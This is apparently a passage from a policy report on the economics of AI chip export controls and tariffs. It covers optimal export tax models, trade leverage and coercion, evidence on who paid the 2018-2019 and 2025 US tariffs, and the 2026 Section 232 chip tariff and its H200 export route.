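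A tax causes less smuggling than a ban only if it lets more chips through. A tax that holds legal sales to the same number as a limit must create the same gap between American and Chinese prices, so smugglers have the same incentive. Chinese developers already pay double the market price for smuggled chips, so a modest tax would do little to discourage them from buying legally.

The US Constitution bars export taxes, although *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Washington approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to selected Chinese customers with a fee attached. Unlike a tax, licences also let officials refuse a military buyer and approve a hospital. But if licences limit the number of chips, they allow more computing power each year as chips get faster, so the limit needs to be on computing power instead.

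### Chips with civilian and military uses

Sturm's w is simply a number that the government chooses. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, derive it from military competition. In their model, households and a defence department in each of two countries buy goods from both. Each government cares about its households' consumption and about the ratio of its own military strength to its rival's. The best export tax in the simplest version is:

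export tax = (1 + m × S) / η of the price the rival pays

Here S is the share of the exports that the rival's military buys, and m is home military spending divided by the rival's. The formula is Sturm's with m × S in place of w. It includes m because raising the price of the rival's military supplies by 1% is worth as much to the home government as lowering the price of its own by 1%, and a 1% price cut saves more for a country that spends more on its military.

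Alekseev and Lin illustrate the idea with American chips. They suppose that roughly 20 cents of each dollar of chips the United States sells to China ends up with the Chinese military. If the United States spends twice as much on its military as China does, a ratio used here only for illustration, m × S is 0.4. If η is 3, the best tax then rises from 33% to 47% of the price, which is well short of a ban. If η is 1.3, because China has few alternatives, 0.4 is enough to justify a ban. How easily China can replace the chips therefore matters at least as much as who uses them.

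Their fuller model also includes the domestic cost of an export tax. About 10 cents of each dollar of chips comes back to American buyers inside imported electronics, which the tax makes more expensive. Alekseev and Lin add that a ban can be the second-best policy if the ideal tax is high enough and the government can choose only between a ban and free trade.

People in the AI debate would dispute the 20-cent figure. If the danger is that China builds weapons with American chips, S is the military's share of purchases. If the danger is that China builds the most capable AI, a chip in a private company's data centre may matter as much as one in a military laboratory, and S is close to 1. The formula can therefore support either narrow controls on military buyers or a ban on all advanced AI chips.

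Alekseev and Lin also calibrate a larger model to a possible conflict between the United States and China, with the rest of the world as a bystander:

- American export policy on its own is weaker than China's, but it becomes much more powerful than China's when the whole Western coalition acts together.
- Reshipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade policy.
- Support for domestic industry has five times the effect of trade policy, since most defence production is domestic.

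The last result concerns weapons and may not apply to AI. But it fits the targeting principle, which favours subsidies for building capacity at home.

### How dependence becomes leverage

A government can also keep selling a technology and use the threat of a cut-off to win concessions. Liu and Yang (2025) build a measure of this leverage in *International Power*. In their two-stage model, countries first make their trade plans. Then a dispute may break out, and one country can threaten to disrupt its exports to the other, which cannot quickly switch suppliers.

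A country has power over a rival to the extent that the rival depends on it more than it depends on the rival. Liu and Yang give more weight to goods with low trade elasticities, which are hard to replace. A dollar of imports with an elasticity of 2 counts five times as much as a dollar of imports with an elasticity of 10. A country that sells goods many others make can therefore run a large trade surplus with a rival and still have little power over it.

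They computed the measure for pairs of countries from 2001 to 2021 and compared it with records of government contacts and the state of each pair's relations. When one country's power over another grew, the two negotiated more. When relations worsened, governments adjusted their trade to build power, for example by limiting imports, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). On this reasoning, a tariff can strengthen a country's bargaining position by reducing its dependence on a rival. A tariff on Taiwanese servers would strengthen its position against China only by making an attack on Taiwan less damaging.

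Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, look more closely at the threat itself. They model a dominant country, which they call a hegemon, and the countries that buy from it:

1. All governments set their industrial and trade policies, knowing that the hegemon may later make demands.
2. The hegemon demands something, such as money, a tariff or a political concession, and threatens to cut off its inputs.
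3. Each target compares its position if it complies and keeps the inputs with its position if it refuses and loses them.

The hegemon's power is the difference between how well off the target is with the hegemon's inputs and how well off it would be with the alternatives. The hegemon can demand no more than that difference. It can increase its power by making its own inputs better or cheaper, or by making the alternatives worse. This is the logic behind selling chips to China to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

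The hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches full control of an input. Clayton and colleagues point out that a country that controls 95% of an input has much more power than one that controls 85%, because the extra 10% outside its control gives a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. In a standard demand model where buyers substitute between suppliers with an elasticity of 3, losing a supplier with a market share s multiplies the effective cost of the input by 1/√(1 − s). The cost rises 4.5-fold if the lost supplier's share is 95% and 2.6-fold if it is 85%. Lowering the share from 55% to 45% only reduces the multiple from 1.5 to 1.35.

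Camba puts the American and allied share of the chipmaking equipment market at roughly 90%. At that level, the coalition would lose a good deal of leverage if Chinese toolmakers gained a few points of market share, or if the Netherlands or Japan left the coalition.

John Sturm Becko, who wrote the sanctions paper as John Sturm, has worked with Daniel O'Connor on the policies countries adopt before a conflict. Their 2024 work on strategic integration studies how a strong country uses such policies to build offensive power. Their *Strategic Resilience* considers a small country whose larger trading partner uses trade taxes to reward or punish it. The small country can subsidise particular kinds of capital in advance, and the best choice depends on how far the two countries disagree about the concessions the larger one wants. China is not a small country, but its support for domestic chipmakers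 follows the same reasoning.

### Why using leverage wears it out

In all these models, leverage depends on how hard an input is to replace. A low elasticity raises the optimal export tax in Sturm's formula and in Alekseev and Lin's, increases power in Liu and Yang's measure, and increases the harm a cut-off does to the target in Clayton and colleagues' model. But a cut-off gives the target a reason to finance a replacement, which raises the elasticity over time.

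*Optimal Trade Policies and Market Power in General Equilibrium Trade Models* gives a formula that shows how quickly an exporting country loses market power as a foreign country replaces imports with its own products. With other taxes at zero, the best export tax is 1/(ε × π) of the domestic price, where ε measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers and π is the share of the foreign country's spending on the good that goes to its own products. If ε is 2 and a quarter of China's chip spending goes to its own companies, the best tax is 200%. If that share rises to half, the best tax falls to 100%.

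Countries sometimes reduce their dependence on a supplier before it cuts them off. In Clayton and colleagues' simplest model, which concerns financial services, every foreign country expects coercion and replaces the hegemon's service entirely with a worse domestic one. All of them end up worse off than in a world without coercion, and the hegemon loses its power. The hegemon would do better to commit in advance to limited demands, so that other countries are willing to depend on it. The United States would find it hard to make such a promise to China after years of tightening chip controls. Camba reports that Beijing has signalled it will limit Chinese companies' access to the H200, even though Washington now allows the sales. This is how the theory predicts a wary target would behave.

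Camba mainly asks whether American or Chinese leverage would last longer if each side fully used its own. Camba considers China's rare earths the weaker source of leverage because other countries have the ores and know how to refine them. After a dispute between China and Japan in 2010, rare earth prices rose as much as tenfold by some estimates, and Japan responded by finding new suppliers and building permanent capacity. Chips are harder to replace because the best ones keep improving, so a rival that copies today's chip is still behind when it succeeds.

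Camba also argues that Chinese purchases of American chips pay for the research that keeps China behind. This is a good reason to sell chips rather than ban them, because a complete ban would end those purchases. The rest of Camba's case, that the technology China is trying to match keeps advancing, does not depend on Chinese money as long as demand elsewhere is strong.

*Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy* shows that a government has an incentive to influence how much effort other countries put into innovation in each sector over time. Even when markets are efficient and the government has a full set of trade policies, its best strategy includes domestic innovation policy. If an export control leads China to spend more on chip research, the American response should therefore include domestic innovation policy as well as trade policy.

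### Denial now or dependence for longer

How soon AI becomes decisive heavily affects whether it is better to cut off a rival or keep it dependent. The International Center for Law & Economics contrasts the views of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Amodei predicted that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and supports strict controls. Thompson doubts that controls work in the long run if AI takes a decade or more to mature.

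If decisive AI comes within two or three years, China has too little time to build its own chip supply, so every chip it lacks matters. If it takes ten years or longer, China may become self-sufficient first, and the controls would then have cost American companies sales and hastened that self-sufficiency. The International Center for Law & Economics also argues that if China no longer needed Taiwanese chips, it would lose less from a war over Taiwan than the United States would, and might be more willing to start one.

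One compromise, selling chips now and cutting off supply just before the decisive moment, would be hard to time because nobody will know the moment in advance. It would also leave the rival with all the chips it had already bought, which keep running for years. A seller gets more lasting leverage from a buyer's dependence on things it must keep buying, such as spare parts and maintenance for chipmaking machines, than from its dependence on chips.

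Washington has also tried allowing sales of weaker chips to China while withholding the best ones. Camba thinks this keeps Chinese companies tied to American hardware and software and holds them below the frontier. For this to work, the permitted chips must be good enough to discourage investment in Chinese alternatives but too weak to build leading models. There may be no such chips, since a company can often make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Beijing can also fund domestic chips regardless of what Nvidia is allowed to sell.

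### A two-country example

The following example compares the two instruments and is not a forecast. Suppose the home country buys 100 units of compute in a year and its rival buys 20. This ratio of 5 is close to the roughly fivefold American lead that Camba takes from public data on supercomputers.

A 25% tariff with a fixed budget cuts home purchases to 86.5, as calculated in the previous section. An export control halves the rival's supply, but the rival recovers half of the loss through leakage, so it ends up with 15 units. The last column shows how long the rival would need to reach the home country's current level if its purchases doubled every year.

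| Policy | Home | Rival | Ratio | Gap | Rival's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 20 | 5.0 | 80 | 28 months |
| Tariff | 86.5 | 20 | 4.3 | 66.5 | 25 months |
| Export control | 100 | 15 | 6.7 | 85 | 33 months |
| Both | 86.5 | 15 | 5.8 | 71.5 | 30 months |

The control adds five months to the lead and the tariff takes away two and a half. Using both looks better than using neither if we measure the lead by the ratio of compute, but worse if we measure it by the gap in compute. The ratio is probably the better guide to model quality, because each doubling of compute tends to bring a similar improvement. The gap may matter more for the number of AI systems a country can run at once.

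Let a be the share of its own compute that the home country loses, d the share of the rival's supply that the control denies, and ℓ the share of the denied supply that leaks back. The new ratio is:

ratio = 5 × (1 − a) / (1 − d × (1 − ℓ))

This is above 5 only when:

a < d × (1 − ℓ)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the control would improve the ratio even if it reduced home compute by a fifth. With 90% leakage, however, a home loss of just 5% would cancel the benefit. The tariff and control together reduce home compute by 13.5%, so they improve on the starting ratio as long as leakage is below 73%.

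A control does not necessarily reduce the home country's compute. While chip factories are full, the chips that China cannot buy become available to others, so the home country's loss, *a*, could even be negative. Over a longer period, *a* could turn positive if chip designers that have lost Chinese customers invest less in new products. A tariff that applies to data centres always makes *a* positive, but the current data-centre exemption keeps it close to zero. A tariff could also send the rival some of the chips that the home country no longer buys. If the rival got one of the 13.5 units, the ratio under the tariff alone would fall from 4.3 to 4.1.

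The example understates the potential value of tariffs because it measures compute in a year without a crisis. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped most deliveries, factories that a tariff had brought to Arizona could be worth more than anything in the table. The example also leaves out several factors that affect the value of a control.

Better algorithms could cancel out the control's effect. A rival with 15 units needs to get only a third more out of each to match what it could have done with 20, and a shortage of chips gives its engineers a strong reason to try. But if they publish their methods, American companies can use them too, which restores the ratio.

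Self-sufficiency would reverse the control's effect over time. Suppose the control initially leaves the rival five units a year short, but also makes the rival's own chip production grow by one unit a year more than it otherwise would. The shortfall then disappears after five years, after which the rival buys more compute each year than it would have without the control. If the extra growth is two units a year, this takes two and a half years. The rival's total stock of chips takes longer to recover, up to twice as long if chips never wear out, because the rival must also make up for the chips it missed earlier.

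Retaliation can change both sides of the condition. Chinese limits on rare earths could raise a by making American hardware scarcer. They can also lower d if Washington relaxes its controls to regain access to the rare earths. According to Camba, China's threats in late 2025 helped it win a pause in an American rule that extended the controls to foreign affiliates of restricted companies.

Finally, a higher ratio does not necessarily make the home country safer. A longer lead would give American developers time to test a dangerous model before releasing it, if they chose to. But a rival that fears falling permanently behind might skip its own tests or take military risks it would otherwise avoid.

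## Measured effects of US tariffs since 2018

Since 2018 the United States has twice raised tariffs enough for economists to measure who pays them. Average duties rose from 1.4% of the value of imports in 2017 to 3.0% in December 2019, after the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on China. They rose again from 2.4% in 2024 to 9.6% in December 2025, the highest level in 80 years, as Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal report in *Tariffs in 2025* (2026).

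### How economists measure who pays

US customs records list the value and quantity of each month's imports by country of origin and product, using some 19,000 product codes. Economists divide value by quantity to get a rough price before duty, then compare goods whose tariffs rose a lot with similar goods whose tariffs rose less. If the before-duty price of the more heavily taxed goods does not fall relative to the others, foreign sellers have not lowered their prices to offset the tariff, and US buyers are paying it.

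Suppose Japan and Britain both sell the United States the same type of pump. The tariff on Japanese pumps rises by 20 percentage points and the tariff on British pumps by 10. Steel has become more expensive, so the British price before duty rises by 3%, but the Japanese price rises by only 1%. An extra 10 points of tariff has gone with a price about 2% lower, so the Japanese makers have absorbed a fifth of the extra tariff and pass-through is 80%. With data on many goods, the same comparison becomes a regression:

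change in log price before duty = product effect + country effect + β × change in log (1 + tariff)

pass-through = 1 + β

The product effect removes price changes shared by all suppliers of a product, such as those caused by more expensive steel. The country effect removes trends common to everything a country sells. If β is −0.10, exporters have absorbed 10% of the tariff and pass-through is 90%.

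Comparisons of this kind miss any general rise in the price of American exports, as Costinot and Werning warned.

### The first round, 2018–2019

Amiti, Redding and Weinstein (2019) found almost no change in import prices before duty, so American buyers paid nearly the whole tariff. By December 2018 the tariffs were costing them $3.2 billion a month in extra tax, and lost efficiency cost another $1.4 billion a month. American manufacturers also raised their prices by about 1 percentage point, because they paid more for inputs and faced less foreign competition.

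Fajgelbaum and three co-authors reached the same conclusion about pass-through in *The Return to Protectionism* (2020). Later work found an exception for iron and steel, whose foreign makers cut their prices over time. Gopinath and Neiman compared December 2017 with December 2019 and estimated pass-through over that period at 80%, lower than the early estimates but still high.

### The 2025 tariffs

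The tariffs importers paid in 2025 were much lower than the announced ones. Gopinath and Neiman calculate that in September the announced rates averaged 27.4% and the collected rates 14.1%. Importers paid the old rates on goods already at sea, and the government exempted many products, including various semiconductors. Importers also claimed the North American trade agreement's exemption for nearly 90% of Canadian and Mexican goods in September, up from less than half in 2024. Some importers evaded the tariffs.

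Most economists have found that American buyers bore nearly all of the tariffs that customs did collect. Besides the two teams already mentioned, New York Fed economists estimated the buyers' share in *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* (February 2026). *America's Own Goal* (2026), by Hinz, Lohmann and colleagues at Germany's Kiel Institute, estimated it from records of individual shipments. *U.S. Import Tariffs in 2025* (2026), by Azzimonti and Titcomb, estimated it for the Richmond Fed.

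| Study | Data | Share borne by American buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Gopinath and Neiman | Customs data, September 2024 to September 2025 | 94% in the working paper, 92% in the journal version |
| *Who Is Paying for the 2025 U.S. Tariffs?* | Customs data to November 2025 | 94% for January to August, 92% for September and October, 86% for November |
| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | Customs data to late 2025 | 90%, or 80% to 100% with other methods |
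| Hinz and colleagues | Over 25 million shipments worth nearly $4 trillion | 96% |
| Azzimonti and Titcomb | Customs data to December 2025 | 98% |

The estimates differ partly because the teams measure the tariff differently. Azzimonti and Titcomb use the duties that customs collected, and they argue that the New York Fed's figure is lower partly because it relies on announced rates, which overstated what importers paid. They acknowledge that their own measure can move with the price for reasons unrelated to exporters' pricing, because the collected rate is duty divided by import value, and import value is also part of the price. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's estimate of 90% is the most careful of these because they address this problem by using only the variation in the collected rate that is predicted by changes in the announced rate.

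The New York Fed's figures suggest that exporters gave larger discounts as the year went on. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal do not find the same pattern. When they compare prices a year apart, they cannot rule out complete pass-through.

Hinz and colleagues also studied two sudden tariff increases, one of 50% on Brazil and one of 25% to 50% on India. Exporters in both countries kept their prices the same and shipped far less. Indian customs records show the same thing from the seller's side.

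*What the data say about prices, exporters, and who bears the cost*, by the pro-tariff Coalition for Prosperous America, argues that unchanged dollar prices do not prove that Americans bear the whole burden of tariffs. The objection has some merit, because the dollar fell in 2025 and foreign companies that kept their dollar prices received less in their own currencies. However, Gopinath and Neiman's estimate hardly changes when they control for exchange rates.

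Even with high pass-through, the country as a whole lost less than buyers did, because the duties went to the Treasury, which collected $264 billion in customs revenue in 2025, and some protected producers earned more. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate a net effect between a loss of 0.13% of GDP and a gain of 0.10%, depending on whether the tariffs raised the price of American exports, which they cannot determine from their data. They estimate that the United States would have lost 0.34% if every country had retaliated in kind.

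### The case that exporters paid nearly half

Freund (2026), in *Tariff Incidence and Market Power*, concluded that foreign exporters absorbed 40% to 50% of the 2025 tariffs, with a preferred estimate that American buyers paid 53%. With an import demand elasticity of 2, the optimal tariff is about 3% if American buyers pay 94% of the tariff and about 44% if they pay 53%.

Freund weights each trade flow by its value, while most other researchers count every combination of product and country equally. Imports are so unevenly distributed that the top 1% of product codes account for more than half of import value and the bottom half for less than 1%, according to *Foreign exporters absorbed nearly half of the 2025 US tariff shock*, a WITA column in which Freund summarises the paper. Within a product, the largest supplying country typically has about half of the American market.

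Weighting can greatly change an estimate of how much of a tariff is passed on to Americans. Suppose ten countries sell a product to the United States. The largest sells $90 million worth and absorbs half of a new tariff, while the other nine sell $10 million worth between them and absorb none of it. Average pass-through is 95% if each country counts equally, which describes the typical exporter, but 55% if countries are weighted by the value of their sales. The weighted average is the right one for estimating national cost because it measures the share of the tariff that Americans pay in total.

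Freund finds that the largest suppliers gave the largest discounts. Countries with only 3% or 4% of the market passed on the full tariff, probably because they had no margin to give up. Chinese toy exporters faced an additional 28 percentage points of tariffs and cut their prices by 22%, while South Korean carmakers faced an additional 22 points and cut theirs by 12%.

But weighting alone does not explain the gap. When Gopinath and Neiman also weighted their data by trade value, pass-through fell only to between 88% and 91%. For 2018–2019 it fell further, to between 64% and 67%. A few huge trade flows dominate the weighted estimates, which makes them much less precise. The 88% estimate has a margin of error of about 26 points either way. Freund's 53% is still below that range, so her choice of countries, months and controls must also contribute to the gap.

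Part of the apparent discount may reflect a change in what Americans bought. Customs records do not distinguish expensive dolls from cheap ones, so the average price falls if importers switch to cheaper dolls, even when no exporter has cut a price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids this problem by tracking the prices of the same items over time. Its index of pre-duty prices for imported dolls, toys and games hardly changed in the year to September 2025, although China had supplied nearly 80% of those imports. That is hard to reconcile with a 22% price cut by Chinese exporters. The evidence for cars is more favourable to Freund, since the bureau's index, adjusted for earlier trends, implies that foreign makers absorbed about a fifth of the tariff.

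In *Tariff Pass-Through and Import Reallocation*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, Ahn, Rotunno and Ruta (2026) found full tariff pass-through for a given product from a given country. But the average before-duty price of a product fell as its tariffs rose, because importers switched to cheaper source countries. Some of those sources were more efficient and some sold lower-quality goods. When importers pay less because the product is worse, the foreign seller is not bearing the tariff.

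Durante and York, in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*, point out that a large share of American trade is between US companies and their foreign affiliates. If an affiliate cuts its price, the customs data record a discount from a foreign exporter, but the money has only moved from one part of an American company to another. The company also has a reason to report a lower price, because it then owes less duty. Foreigners may therefore have borne less than Freund's 47%.

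Other research is consistent with Freund's. Durante and York cite work by Ganapati and Hottman that lowers the estimate of pass-through for 2018–2019 to 60%. When Americans order less, exporters ship smaller batches, and each unit costs more to supply. An exporter that keeps its price the same therefore absorbs a cost that the standard method does not count.

American buyers probably paid most of the 2025 tariffs, though a share of 80% would fit the evidence about as well as 95%. Refunds have since changed who gains, because after the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, customs began returning the money to importers, including any part that foreign exporters had absorbed by lowering their prices.

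### Which estimate fits AI hardware

American buyers would probably bear nearly all of a chip tariff today, because data centres have few alternatives to Nvidia's chips and Nvidia can sell scarce chips elsewhere. Although a few large sellers dominate AI hardware, they have less reason to absorb a tariff than a South Korean carmaker, which loses customers to Ford and Toyota when it raises its American prices. Nvidia might cut its prices if supply caught up with demand.

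The evidence by industry gives this view some support. Azzimonti and Titcomb found pass-through of 94% for capital goods, the category that includes computers and industrial machines. Gopinath and Neiman found no clear link between pass-through and the concentration of supply in a few countries. Car seats and interior parts, nearly 70% of which come from Mexico, had pass-through of about 100%.

For semiconductors and other electronic components, the official price index implies pass-through of more than 130%. A tariff should not make foreign sellers raise their prices, so strong demand for chips probably explains the excess over 100%. For communications equipment, pass-through was only about 40%. Neither figure is a good guide to the effects of a large tariff on AI servers, because computers entered the United States almost duty-free in 2025.

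### Prices of American-made goods

Tariffs raise prices by a smaller percentage for shoppers than for importers, because the import price is only part of the shop price. If a shop pays $20 for an imported toy and sells it for $100, a 10% tariff adds $2 to its costs. Passing on the full $2 raises the shop price by 2%.

*The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-Through into Consumer Prices* (Amiti, Heise and Weinstein, 2026) estimates that about 26% of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. A 10-point increase would raise the price of an affected type of good by 2.6% compared with less affected goods. Just over a third of this effect comes from goods made in the United States. American manufacturers pay more for imported parts, and also raise their profit margins because competing imports cost more. These indirect effects take nine to twelve months to appear.

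Because of the delay, studies of the first few months understate the cost. Nearly half of surveyed companies that had paid tariffs still planned to raise prices because of them, according to a July post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026). Federal Reserve economists estimate that tariffs had raised the prices of consumer goods other than food and energy by 3.1% by February 2026, according to Reason's *Without Tariffs, Inflation Would Have Dropped to Pre-Pandemic Levels During 2025* (2026).

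The same mechanisms could affect companies that build data centres. A company whose own imports are exempt may still pay more for American cooling equipment because of tariffs on the metal and parts used to make it.

### Factories and jobs

Advocates of tariffs accept higher prices in order to rebuild industry, so the effect on the protected factories matters as much as the effect on prices. The main study of the 2018–2019 tariffs, published by Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce in 2024, separated three effects on each manufacturing industry: protection from imports, higher input costs, and foreign retaliation against its exports.

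Azzimonti and Titcomb explain how to calculate the first two. Suppose Americans buy $100 billion of a metal product a year, of which $40 billion is imported. If the tariff rises by 10 percentage points, the extra duty equals 4% of the American market, which is the industry's protection. A machine maker that spends a fifth of its input and wage budget on the metal product then faces a cost increase of 0.8%. Adding up these increases across all inputs gives the machine maker's total exposure.

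Flaaen and Pierce found that industries more exposed to the tariffs lost manufacturing jobs on balance, because input costs and retaliation lowered employment by more than protection raised it. David Autor and colleagues found no significant job gains in the local areas with the most protection, and job losses in the areas that China's retaliation hit hardest. Incomes may have behaved differently from jobs. Fajgelbaum and his co-authors simulated the 2018–2019 tariffs and calculated that incomes in the more protected regions rose relative to the rest.

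The effects in 2025 look smaller than those in 2018–2019. Azzimonti and Titcomb applied Flaaen and Pierce's approach to unemployment in about 3,100 counties. Counties with more protected industries had slightly lower unemployment, and those with higher input costs had slightly fewer people in the labour force. In counties with more than 500,000 jobs, the tariffs lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.03 percentage points. Few countries other than China retaliated in 2025, which may explain part of the difference. Comparisons between counties do not measure any effect that the whole country shares.

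National figures show no manufacturing revival so far. Manufacturing employment fell by 0.53% in 2025, as Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal note, though it might have fallen without the tariffs too. Gopinath and Neiman calculate that the 2025 tariffs raised manufacturers' costs by the equivalent of a 1.06-point tax on production costs, and a 3.9-point tax for heavy trucks. Of the industries where this tax equivalent exceeded 2 points, 86% raised prices faster than their earlier trend, according to NBER's *The Pass-Through of US Tariffs* (2026).

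Investment is harder to assess because factories take years to plan and build. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal know of no clear evidence that foreign companies have built American plants to avoid tariffs since 2018, though in theory they may do so. Governments have promised large investments in trade negotiations. Japan, for example, agreed to invest $550 billion in American production in fields that include semiconductors and AI, but it is too early to measure the results. Tariffs on imported machines also make factories more expensive to build.

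### Trade with China and technological position

The tariffs reduced direct trade with China. China's share of American imports fell from 23% in December 2017 to 7% in December 2025, and Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal estimate that the 2025 tariffs alone cut Chinese exports to the United States by about 30%. Most of the lost trade went to other Asian countries, such as Vietnam and Thailand. Some goods from those countries may still contain Chinese parts or have been rerouted from China. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found no sign that the tariffs shifted imports towards America's allies.

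A government can learn little from this evidence about its position in the AI race. The pass-through studies can help predict how much of a chip tariff American data centres would pay, but they do not measure how much compute those data centres would then buy, how good the resulting models would be, or whether the country would have more chips in a blockade. The 2025 tariffs were also a poor test of these effects because they fell mostly on other goods. In December 2025 duties averaged 1.0% on advanced information and communications products, compared with 13.4% on goods that the Census Bureau does not class as advanced technology.

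## Tariffs on AI hardware in 2025 and 2026

Importers paid very little duty on computers and chips in 2025 because the Trump administration exempted both products from its largest tariffs. It has also exempted most AI hardware from its newer tariffs. The one tariff aimed at AI chips applies mainly to chips bound for China.

### The 2025 exemptions

Trump announced emergency tariffs on nearly all trading partners on 2 April 2025. Within ten days, Customs and Border Protection exempted smartphones, computers, chips and some other electronics. According to TweakTown's *President Trump removes tariffs off semiconductors, PC chips headed to the US*, the exemption covered $390 billion of imports, including $101 billion from China, and was meant to give companies time to move production to the United States.

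Chinese hardware still faced other duties. A 20% tariff applied to all Chinese goods, and a 50% tariff applied to Chinese semiconductors under Section 301 (EY, 2025). In December 2025 the USTR scheduled a further increase for 23 June 2027 without naming the rate. These duties added little to the cost of American AI, because the servers came mostly from Taiwan and Mexico. Mexican goods that met the rules of the North American trade agreement entered duty-free.

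The largest exemption from the emergency tariffs was for computers and their parts. It covered $34 billion of imports a month, according to Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*. If companies had kept buying the same amount, even a 10% tariff would have cost them $3.4 billion a month.

AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study described in Fortune (2026). Imports of these products had grown 73% since 2023, while other imports had grown 3%. The figures show how much a tariff on AI hardware would have cost, but they do not measure the exemption's effect, because demand for AI would probably have raised imports even with a tariff.

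Data centres paid more for metal under the Section 232 tariffs, which also cover some finished goods that contain a lot of metal. The United States imports about 26% of its steel and half of its aluminium. When the administration revised the tariffs in April 2026, it explicitly excluded server racks and the circuit boards that carry AI chips, according to CSIS.

### The January 2026 chip tariff

The Commerce Department opened a Section 232 investigation into chip imports on 1 April 2025. For months before and after, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100%, according to American Action Forum.

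The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was much narrower. The text is in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Commerce had found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that this dependence threatens national security. Trump accepted the finding and imposed a 25% duty from 15 January. An importer owes the duty only if a product meets three conditions, which White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains:

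1. It belongs to one of three customs categories for computer processing units, other computer units and their parts.
2. It is, or contains, a logic chip within one of two narrow bands of processing performance and memory speed.
3. Its intended use is not exempt.

The lower band covers chips with a "total processing performance" between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H200 falls in this band. It does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 15,832, and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The upper band covers AMD's MI325X. The tariff doesn't apply to Nvidia's older H100, because its memory is too slow, or to the newer Blackwell chips,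 because they are too powerful for either band.

The exempt uses include almost anything an American buyer would do with such a chip: use in US data centres, research, repairs, startups, consumer products, factories and government. Commerce can add any other use that it thinks strengthens the domestic supply chain. Importers claim an exemption by entering a code on the customs form, but the instructions do not specify what proof importers need.

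Processing units worth $143.2 billion entered almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, which Hsiao attributes to the data-centre exemption. The tariff's performance bands probably explain more of it, because they exclude servers built around Blackwell chips, whatever their use. Ending the exemption would therefore raise little money unless the government also widened the bands. CCIA estimates what data centres would pay under a tariff on all their imported computing equipment, which is much broader than the January tariff would be without its exemption.

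American Action Forum estimates that the January tariff may cost as little as $4 billion a year. If that entire cost is duty, the tariff applies to $16 billion of imports a year, or about 6% of annual imports of processing units at the early 2026 pace.

### An import tax that works as an export fee

Chips bound for Chinese data centres do not qualify for any of the listed exemptions. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, but in January 2026 the Commerce Department made independent testing in the United States a condition of their export licences. The chips therefore travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays the 25% duty and a laboratory tests them, and then go on to China.

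Customs normally refunds nearly all the duty on imported goods that are later exported, a refund known as *drawback*. Trump's proclamation rules out drawback for this tariff, so the Treasury keeps the money. White & Case infers that the tariff was designed to do this, because Trump had already announced that the United States would receive 25% of the sales.

Earlier, in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling two weaker chips in China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for export licences. The arrangement did not involve customs, and its legal basis was weak because the Constitution bans export taxes and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

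| | H20 arrangement (2025) | H200 tariff (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 15% | 25% |
| What it applies to | Revenue from sales in China | Value declared to US customs |
| Legal form | Agreement with the company | Import duty under Section 232 |
| Route to China | Direct from Asia | Through the United States |

The higher rate does not guarantee more revenue. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip in China for $100. If it declares the full $100 to customs, it owes $25, compared with $15 under the H20 arrangement. If customs instead accepted the chip's $25 production cost as the declared value, the duty would be $6.25. The tariff raises more than a 15% share of revenue only if the declared value is above 60% of the selling price.

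The tariff is easier to defend in court than the revenue share because it formally applies when a chip enters the United States, not when it leaves. A court could still consider its effect. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a federal harbour tax on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo, not on the services exporters used. The security argument for the H200 tariff is also awkward, since a chip re-exported to China does not make the United States more dependent on imports. Nvidia is the company most likely to sue, but it has little reason to challenge a charge that comes with permission to sell.

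In the AI race, this tariff works more like a loose export control than like protection for American factories. Chinese buyers or Nvidia bear the cost, while American data centres still pay the untaxed price. The tariff discourages some Chinese purchases, but the licences limit how much compute China can buy. The tariff also gives the Treasury a financial interest in approving more sales, which could weaken the controls over time.

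### The second phase

The January tariff was the first of two planned phases. For the second, Commerce recommended a "significant" tariff on a broader range of semiconductors, with lower rates for companies that invest in American chip production. Trump asked for a progress report on trade negotiations within 90 days, and for an update by 1 July on the market for chips used in US data centres, so he could decide whether to change the tariff.

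Stan reported that Commerce had not published the data-centre update by late August. Trump had ordered Commerce to inform him rather than the public, so he may have received it. Data-centre companies could not tell whether the exemption would last, and the government had released no details of the relief for companies that invest.

Politico then reported, citing eight unnamed sources, that the administration was considering tariffs on laptops, game consoles and data-centre servers as well as chips (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). Commerce officials had suggested privately that the January exemptions might not carry over to the new tariffs. Four of the sources said Lutnick wanted to base each company's duty-free chip quota on how much it had promised to produce in the United States. The officials were also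 discussing a gradual phase-in and might still change the plan substantially.

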